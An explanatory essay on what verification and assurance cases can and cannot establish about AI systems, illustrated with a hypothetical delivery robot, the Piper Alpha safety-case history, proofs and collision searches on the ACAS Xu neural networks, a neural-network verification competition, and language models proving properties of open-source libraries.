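# What verification can and cannot show about whether an AI system behaves as required

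## What verification is meant to show

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Engineers verify aircraft, railway signals, nuclear reactors and the software inside them, and in several of these industries regulators will not let a system operate until it has been verified. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to verify. Most current AI systems rest on neural networks, programs that acquire their behaviour by training on examples, so no engineer wrote that behaviour down. Companies, researchers and governments still describe AI as verified, assured or trustworthy, but these claims differ considerably in strength. The meaning of each claim depends on what its makers compared the system with and how they made the comparison.

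### From a need to a machine in a corridor

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. The people who work there need it not to run into them, and they need other things from it that they may never have thought about. Desired behaviour is all that the people affected by a system need from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement is a written statement of something the system must or must not do, such as the manufacturer's rule that the robot must stop before it touches a person.

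That sentence is clear to an office worker but not much use to a programmer, because the robot's computer receives camera images and sends motor commands, while touching a person happens in the corridor. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes requirements, which concern the environment, from a specification, which gives the builder enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about that environment. More simply, a specification is a set of requirements precise enough to check. The engineers specify that the robot never exceeds 1.5 metres per second. They also specify that whenever its detector (a camera and a neural network that picks out people) reports a person within 3 metres ahead, the controller applies the brake within 0.2 seconds and holds it until the detector reports a clear path. They then build the robot and put it into use.

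Development runs from desired behaviour to written requirements, to the built system, to its behaviour in use. Verification shows that the built system meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification captures the desired behaviour. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm suggested a pair of questions that people in the field still repeat. In the wording of GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* likewise describes verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as trying the product under realistic conditions to see whether it serves typical users.

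The remaining link is between the built robot and what it does on a given day, which depends on the building as much as on the robot. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) accounts for this by splitting the whole task into four claims. Validation covers the claims that the requirements match what the customer intends and that the assumptions describe the world correctly. Verification covers the claims that, given those assumptions, the specification satisfies the requirements and the finished system satisfies the specification. Verification therefore always relies on assumptions that it does not itself establish.

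Specifications become less precise with AI. The robot's specification depends on the word "person", and nobody can write out what a person looks like in terms of pixels, so the engineers instead train the network on thousands of labelled pictures. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, treats such training data as a partial expression of the requirements. Here, the pictures show what counts as a person. The guide also warns that autonomous systems tend to have vague requirements because they are meant for uncertain surroundings, and that it is hard to show that a system has satisfied a vague requirement. An engineer can check the brake against a number, but can check the detector only against examples. If the pictures include no wheelchair users, the specification in effect omits them too.

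### Proof and test

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a model of the system has a stated property for every input the model covers. Suppose the property is that a robot stops before an approaching person reaches it. Let v be the robot's speed, t the delay before its brake acts, a its deceleration after that, and u the person's walking speed. The robot travels vt + v²/2a metres before stopping. This takes t + v/a seconds, during which the person covers u(t + v/a) metres. If v is 1.5 metres per second, t is 0.2 seconds, a is 1.5 metres per second squared and u is 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, they cover a total of 1.05 + 1.68 = 2.73 metres. The robot triggers its brake when the person is 3 metres away, so it stops in time. The total only shrinks for a slower robot, a quicker or stronger brake or a slower walker, so this one calculation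 covers infinitely many situations, which no amount of testing could do. But the proof applies only to the model, and finding out whether a real brake slows a loaded robot that fast takes a physical test. Rushby also warns that the proof-checking software may be unsound and that the formulas may not mean what their readers take them to mean. He points to studies of formally verified systems whose proofs had removed one class of fault but left others that people found later.

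Empirical verification uses tests, simulation or use to infer how the system behaves in general. A physical test has the great advantage of examining the real robot, with its actual camera and slightly worn brake pads, but any test covers only the runs somebody tried. Suppose the manufacturer stages 2,000 encounters with volunteers and the robot touches no one. A robot that fails on average once in every 1,000 encounters would still have about a one in seven chance of completing 2,000 independent trials without a failure. Even this calculation is generous to the tests, because it assumes that the volunteers behave like the people who will later use the corridor. For learned components, *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario and for test data that the developers kept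 out of training. Dstl compares training on the test data to giving a student the exam paper along with the answers.

The two kinds of evidence can share a load, and Rushby gives the arithmetic. Let p be one's confidence that the system contains no fault at all, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any given occasion. Then:

probability of failure on an occasion = (1 − p) × q

On Rushby's reading, early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect set p, the probability that a system has no faults, to zero. They then demanded enough random testing to show that q, the probability that a faulty system fails on a given occasion, was below one in 1,000. If they had accepted careful design and analysis as grounds for 90 per cent confidence that the system had no faults, they could have reached the same result with far less testing, because q would only have had to be below one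 in 100. Over a long service life p matters even more, because the chance of getting through n occasions without a failure is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ, and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

High confidence that a conventional system has no faults comes largely from understanding how it works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot support the highest levels of confidence, and that nobody can currently understand a trained network well enough to supply the rest. They prefer to surround the network with simpler, conventionally engineered parts that catch its mistakes. On that view, the office robot should have a plain pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the motor regardless of what the network outputs. The bumper would not keep the robot from touching anyone, but it would limit the harm, and engineers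 could verify it completely.

### The assurance case

Drawing a conclusion about a system from different kinds of evidence about its parts requires an argument. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the components. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assurance case must also include its assumptions, which it takes as given.

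The top claim about the robot might be that it stops before it touches a person when it operates on the dry, level floors of this building, among people who walk towards it no faster than 1.4 metres per second. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector reports every person ahead by the time they are 3 metres away | 2,000 trials with volunteers in the building's corridors, without a miss |
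| The controller applies the brake within 0.2 seconds of a report and holds it until the path is clear | A computer-checked proof about the control program, and timing measurements on the robot's own computer |
| The brake slows the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second in each second | 200 stops from full speed, with a full load, on the building's floors |

The stopping-distance sum connects the sub-claims to the top claim. Rushby wants reviewers to judge that sum and the evidence in the table's right-hand column by different standards. The sum is a matter of logic, so if all three sub-claims are true and the assumptions hold, the top claim must follow. If a reviewer can imagine a case where it doesn't, the argument is flawed. The evidence has to be weighed, and someone must decide whether 2,000 trials are enough.

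A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the case. For example, a person might step out of an office doorway one metre in front of the robot. The detector cannot report someone at 3 metres if they were behind a wall at that distance, so the first sub-claim in the table is false as it stands. The engineers can answer the defeater by making the robot slow to 0.3 metres per second as it passes doorways, which the same formula says gives a combined distance of 0.65 metres. The case then needs a further sub-claim, that the robot knows where all the doorways are. Alternatively, they can accept the defeater and state in the case that the robot may bump into people who step out suddenly. They must not leave it out. Rushby's standard for a finished case is that its makers have looked so thoroughly for defeaters that they can imagine no new information that would change their minds. This is a demanding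 standard because people tend to look for support for what they already believe, so Rushby recommends having several reviewers with different points of view attack the case. Dstl warns that a team that has found no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough.

Even a good case does not guarantee that a system will behave as required. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands.

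### Piper Alpha

The safety case gained its standing largely because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of the North Sea oil platform started a series of fires that destroyed it and killed 167 men. The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary presented its findings to the House of Commons on 12 November 1990. According to the statement in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies. The courts had convicted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. Cullen criticised the inspection system for giving too little weight to auditing how Occidental managed safety.

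The inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, as quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Under the 1992 regulations that followed, the operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation on the British continental shelf unless the safety regulator, HSE, had accepted its safety case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

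Cullen adopted an existing method. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, points out that nuclear plants already needed a safety case under their licences and that the offshore industry came to the method late. Chemical manufacturers on land had been required to write safety cases since 1984, after the accidents at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. The offshore rules had more legal force. Cullen (1996), in the lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explained that under the 1984 rules the regulator could demand improvements but did not formally accept or reject a case. Offshore, operators needed an accepted case to operate, and they could be prosecuted for departing from the procedures in it.

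Wilkinson, who worked for the Australian government's offshore safety section, thought that most of the benefit of a safety case came from writing it, before any regulator had read it. While writing its case, one operator discovered that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe on its platform had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent some £6 million on modifications. But Wilkinson also reports that inspectors found badly run installations whose safety cases made them look good, and well-run ones whose cases didn't show how well they were run. This is one of the reasons the method has critics.

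### Four ways a sound-looking argument fails

The same drift can happen to the robot. Suppose every sub-claim in its case is true. The fire alarm goes off, forty people hurry down the corridor, and the robot brakes for the first of them and stands there, as its specification demands, in the middle of the escape route. It has touched nobody. The occupants needed a clear way out and **nobody had written that need down**, so no proof or test against the specification could have exposed the problem. Rushby remarks that customers leave many expectations unspoken, such as not being hurt or not losing their data, and that critical systems therefore need a hazard analysis, a deliberate search for everything that could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby trace a number of notorious accidents, among them Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, to unforeseen interactions in which parts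 may each have worked according to their requirements. In their view the cause is often that engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. The robot's engineers thought about a robot and a pedestrian, and left out the building. (A stricter demand, innocuity, is that whatever a system contains beyond its specification should have no unacceptable effect.)

The plainest failure is that the robot does not meet the requirement. Suppose a visitor faints and lies on the carpet. The people in the training pictures and the volunteers in the 2,000 trials were all standing, walking or sitting, and the network misclassifies the visitor as a rolled-up rug. Verification is meant to catch this kind of error. Rushby thinks the purpose of tests in an assurance case is to justify belief in a sub-claim. In his view, the usual response, that the manufacturer should have tested more, misunderstands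 that purpose. The trials did not justify the words "every person" even on the day the manufacturer signed the case.

Sometimes the robot works exactly as its builders intended, but the world differs from what they assumed. If a cleaner has mopped the corridor and the brake slows the robot only half as fast on the wet floor, the 1.5 in the formula becomes 0.75, and the combined distance rises from 2.73 to 4.88 metres. The brake still comes on at 3 metres, which is now too late. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking no longer holds. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified version of a well-known case from aviation. An aircraft should be able to use reverse thrust only when it is moving along the runway. The software cannot observe that directly, so the specification allows reverse thrust when sensors detect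 that the wheels are turning, assuming that an aircraft on the runway is moving exactly when its wheels turn. In 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. It was moving fast, but the system did not register a normal landing in time, and the aircraft overran the runway.

Finally, the evidence may be good but **come from other conditions or an earlier version**. The company that supplies the robot's detector sends out an improved network overnight. The new network may well be better on average, but all 2,000 trials tested the old one, so nobody knows whether the new one misses somebody the old one would have seen. Rushby treats this as a standard defeater, because test results count only for the exact software that was tested. Dstl extends the point to data and hardware, and advises testing again after any change to either. It notes that the computer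 inside a vehicle may represent numbers less precisely than the one on which engineers trained the network. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI products depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the product's owner cannot keep the system as the safety case describes it.

These failures may not be apparent from the argument itself. A reader of the robot's case would find a proof, 2,200 successful trials and a correct calculation. To find the weakness, the reader has to ask the people who made the case exactly what they claimed, what they assumed about the world and the people in it, and what the case leaves out. The reader also has to ask what evidence they used, and which version of the system and which conditions it came from. The same questions apply to an office robot, an aircraft or a language model.

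## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: rules proved, collisions found

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers have been developing a successor, ACAS X, whose drone variant, ACAS Xu, advises turning left or right. An early prototype of ACAS Xu used neural networks and has become one of the most popular test cases for verifying them. One group proved that the networks satisfy several sensible rules. Another group later found that a drone can follow the networks' advice perfectly and still collide with another aircraft.

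### From a table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS Xu originally worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large lookup table. The table takes seven inputs: the distance between the drone and the other aircraft (called the intruder), the direction in which the intruder lies, the direction in which it is heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the system's previous advice. The table scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

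This table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a computer certified for flight. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing it with 45 small networks that together fit into less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft share an altitude. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces the five scores. It has 300 internal units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

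An engineer can, in principle, check a table entry by entry, but a network also accepts every distance and angle between those entries and might give absurd advice at one nobody has tried. Developers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough to rule out faults in the networks. They wrote a program, Reluplex, to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range.

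The best-known property says that if an intruder is dead ahead and approaching, the network must advise a turn. The formal version applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and heading almost directly towards the drone, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. "Clear of conflict" must not then have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the 45 networks in a total of just under eight hours. The property exempts the other three, which are used when the aircraft are at least a minute from sharing an altitude and no turn has so far been needed.

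The formal version is much narrower than the rule as stated in words. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so when they are 1,800 feet apart they are less than a second from meeting. In that time a strong turn would move the drone sideways by little more than 20 feet. The proof shows that the networks do not give a plainly wrong answer in this situation, but even the right answer comes too late to help two aircraft at the same altitude.

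Katz and colleagues checked ten properties in all.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| An intruder dead ahead and approaching triggers a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
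| An intruder dead ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the drone, triggers a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four rules about particular regions, such as a strong right turn for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| With a large gap in altitude, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large gap in altitude and a previous weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Counterexample |

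Katz and colleagues report that the counterexamples to the second property, found in 35 networks, were later judged acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may keep turning even though the intruder is far away. In the terms used earlier, verification had exposed a failure of validation, because the property required something that nobody needed. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault, a disagreement between the network and the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The property about strong turns, for which Reluplex ran out of time, covers every position, every heading and the full range of speeds.

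### How a proof about a network works

The internal units of these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. If someone knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and finding its largest and smallest values would be easy. But 300 units that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

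Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. They start with the range of each input, work out the range of each unit in the first layer, use these to find the ranges in the second layer, and continue to the output. A network with two units is enough to show how this works and where it goes wrong. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and suppose the property to prove is that y is never more than 1.5.

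The first unit, ReLU(x), lies between 0 and 2, and the second, ReLU(x − 1), lies between 0 and 1. Their difference, y, therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but inconclusive, because its upper end is above 1.5. It is not a counterexample either, because y could reach 2 only if x were 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second. Both units receive the same x, but plain interval bounds do not account for this.

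The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is between 1 and 2, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two cases give a range of [0, 1], which proves that y ≤ 1.5. The verifier also has to keep the formulas x and x − 1 so that the x can cancel. With plain intervals, the second case would give [1, 2] minus [0, 1], or [0, 2], and the proof would fail again.

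In a real network the verifier splits on one unit, recalculates the bounds and often finds that many other units are now fixed on or off. Reluplex combines this with a search for an input that violates the property. It assigns values to all the units, some of which may temporarily break the network's rules, and repairs these violations one at a time with a method based on the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit. If the search finds values that obey all the network's rules and violate the property, they are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units settled the rest.

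The general problem has been proved NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The 41 proofs of the first property in the table took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total.

### Advice that leads to a collision

All these properties concern a single run of a network, which produces one piece of advice. In flight, the drone turns for a second, both aircraft move, and the system runs again, often with a different network because the previous advice has changed. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, argue that even a network that satisfies every single-run property may not keep aircraft apart. Separation depends on where a whole sequence of turns takes the drone, which no single-run property describes. Engineers call the single-run question open-loop and the whole-system question closed-loop. A closed-loop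 proof needs a model of how aircraft move as well as the networks.

Bak and Tran chose a very favourable model. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The drone has perfect sensors and follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. A collision is defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, which the industry calls a near mid-air collision. The drone may fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200, the ranges for which the developers had trained the networks.

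They then searched backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, the last advice, and whether the aircraft had been flying level or approaching each other in altitude. For each group, they calculated where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those situations, and kept only the situations in which the networks would have given the drone the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If no earlier situation remains, the collisions in that group cannot happen. If the search reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a harmless start to a collision.

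There are infinitely many earlier situations, so Bak and Tran rounded the inputs before passing them to the networks, at first to roughly the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. That left a finite number to try. But rounding can change the advice, so a collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, Bak and Tran made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure must eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original one.

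Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one case, the drone flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, and their published starting positions imply that they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns until the drone is back in the intruder's path. After 54 seconds they are 254 feet apart.

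Other collisions had different causes. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another, the intruder was flying at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passed directly behind the drone, and its measured direction, one of the network's inputs, jumped from −180 to +180 degrees even though the aircraft had hardly moved relative to each other. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the jump in direction probably caused the collision.

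These findings are more convincing because the analysis assumed favourable conditions, so a faulty sensor, a slow response or a swerving intruder cannot explain the collisions. However, the system studied was an early prototype, and the collisions do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

### What the whole-system proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the inputs rounded more finely, to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. They proved that the rounded system has no collisions under these conditions, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system with the drone flying at 964.

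The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs, and the original system can be unsafe even when a finely rounded version is safe. A manufacturer could solve this by building the rounded version, which Bak and Tran suggest could be attractive for certification, though it would usually perform slightly worse. The favourable assumptions are harder to deal with, because few real flights involve perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

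The researchers also tested how well random simulation would have found collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in the developers' original evaluation. In level flight, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters, so a single batch would probably have contained none. The simulations also missed collisions at higher speeds. In 150 million simulated encounters in level flight, no drone flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

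These rates do not predict how often real drones would collide, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range. The developers had drawn theirs from models of real air traffic and included sensor errors. They estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000 encounters, but could not tell whether the sensor errors or the networks were responsible. Such evaluations usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do very well by that measure and still steer some drones into aircraft they would otherwise have missed.

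### When rounding makes a proof untrue

Most proofs about networks treat every number as exact, but the computer on an aircraft stores only a limited number of digits. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 because the computer rounds the result. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and different chips and programs may add them in a different order.

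The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they matter when two scores are almost equal. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for a right turn is always lower than the score for "clear of conflict", but in one situation the two differ by only a ten-millionth. The proof can be correct for the mathematical network while the onboard computer gets the two scores in the opposite order and tells the drone to carry on instead of turning right. Errors this small don't threaten the property y ≤ 1.5 in the small example, because y never exceeds 1, which is half a unit below the limit.

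The verifier's own calculations can go wrong in the same way. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it had grown too large. This made them more confident in the results, but they acknowledge that it did not guarantee the results were correct. Some newer verifiers calculate bounds wide enough to allow for rounding errors.

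Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples in this annual contest between verification programs violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. Under the second rule, the number of wrong answers attributed to CORA, one of the verifiers, rose from 2 to 20.

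The organisers changed the rules the following year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a tolerance can relax the property being checked, so one program may prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed one, and both are correct. They now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the property's conditions exactly, and they run the network with fixed software versions. They admit that this only makes borderline results repeatable, and that no verdict on such cases holds for every machine.

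### Large networks, narrow questions

The competition also shows how much the methods have improved since 2017. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties, each with a limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days to check. The other networks have between a few hundred and 138 million parameters.

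| Network | Parameters | What the verifiers had to show |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017, with five inputs |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One given picture keeps its label when between one and all 150,528 of its input values change slightly |
| Randomly generated "lattice" networks | Up to 67 million | The single output stays above or below a given number, with two inputs |
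| Classifiers of indoor objects | Up to 7.4 million | An object keeps its label when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny angle |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A small picture keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controlled system stays within its safety limits from every certified state, with two to six inputs |

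The difficulty of a problem depends less on the number of parameters than on how many units are undecided, meaning that they could be either on or off within the range of inputs that the property covers. If only one pixel of a picture changes slightly, most units in even a very large network stay as they were, so the verifier has few to split into on and off cases. If a network has only two inputs, the verifier can cut their range into small squares and deal with each one separately. One set of problems in the competition uses a network rewritten to compute exactly the same outputs with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

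So the largest networks are checked for the narrowest properties. A proof about VGG16 covers only one photograph and small changes to it. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, but those networks have 10,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16. The control-system problems come closest to Bak and Tran's question because their designers built the equations of motion into the network, but these networks are among the smallest in the competition.

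Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but so far this has made it less accurate. The 2026 competition included image classifiers trained in this way. One of them labelled 57 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For only 35 per cent of the test pictures could a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 8/255. α,β-CROWN was run on 60,000 such problems across six classifiers and failed to answer 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds.

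A verifier is a program and may have bugs, so the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that report a proof where none exists. This check has become more relevant now that AI writes some of the verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Kaulen and colleagues named a stricter check as a longer-term goal for the competition: verifiers would have to output a proof that a separate program could examine.

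### The distance to language models

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGG16. Their structure also makes them harder to verify. Almost all of them are transformers, which multiply internal values by each other, so splitting units into on and off does not reduce the network to a linear formula. The vision transformers in the competition were designed with only two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. These small networks label only about 60 per cent of their test pictures correctly.

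Better methods and more computing power may make it possible to verify larger networks, but they will not supply a specification. Each ACAS Xu property is a short list of inequalities between numbers with a known meaning, such as distances and speeds. A language model takes in text, and nobody knows how to write "the answer does not help anyone build a weapon" as inequalities between its inputs and outputs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, states that formal verification has serious difficulties with scale and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form.

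One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, does involve language. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts these lists into two classes. The designers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier has to show that the small network puts every point in the box into the right class. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any phrasing of the question whose list falls outside the box.

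Bak and Tran's question is even harder to answer for a language model. They could search backwards because they had a complete list of collisions and simple equations for how aircraft turn. A language model produces a fragment of a word in each run and adds it to its next input, so even a short answer takes hundreds of runs. If the model works as an agent, its actions also change files and websites and affect people, and there are no equations of motion for those. For programs in general, some questions of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them for every program. The safeNLP designers propose a more limited use for verification, in which a small verified network screens the text that users send to a larger model. A proof could then cover the filter, but the larger model would still need another kind of evidence.

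## Software proved correct by language models

Language models have become very good at proving things about other software, although nobody can yet prove much about large language models themselves. To prove something about a program, a researcher writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

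For decades such proofs took so much work that few people attempted them. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. Finished in 2009, it shows that the code does what its specification requires on every input. The program has 8,700 lines, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that each line of program required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of labour.

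Proving longer programs correct looked hopeless. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on computer security, concludes from limited data that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. Linux is about 4,000 times as long as seL4. Even if the seL4 proof had needed only 8 person-years, which its team thought achievable, a proof of Linux would need 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years.

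### From a test to a theorem

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification start-up. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

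Anthropic and Theorem did not write 123 specifications from scratch. They started from fuzz tests, in which one program bombards another with huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and hands it to the library, perhaps as a picture to decode. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about every string up to a certain length:

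for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

To exit normally, the program must not crash, fail any check its programmers built in, or make a memory-safety error, such as reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

Suppose a picture decoder reads a colour number from a file and looks it up in a table of 16 colours, numbered 0 to 15. The file stores the number as one byte, so it can be anything from 0 to 255. To prove that the lookup stays inside the table, the prover must show that the number is below 16 whenever the program reaches the lookup. If an earlier line rejects larger numbers, the proof can use that fact. If no earlier line does, a file with colour number 200 is a counterexample, and somebody has to fix the decoder before a proof is possible.

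Claude did this for 239 entry points. It found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Rocq's checker confirmed the finished proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, about 5,000 times as long as the seL4 proof. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications that Claude could not prove. It has invited others to check the work.

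The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same source code. The proofs also cover only what the entry points do, so an application that calls a library function in some other way may still crash. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs.

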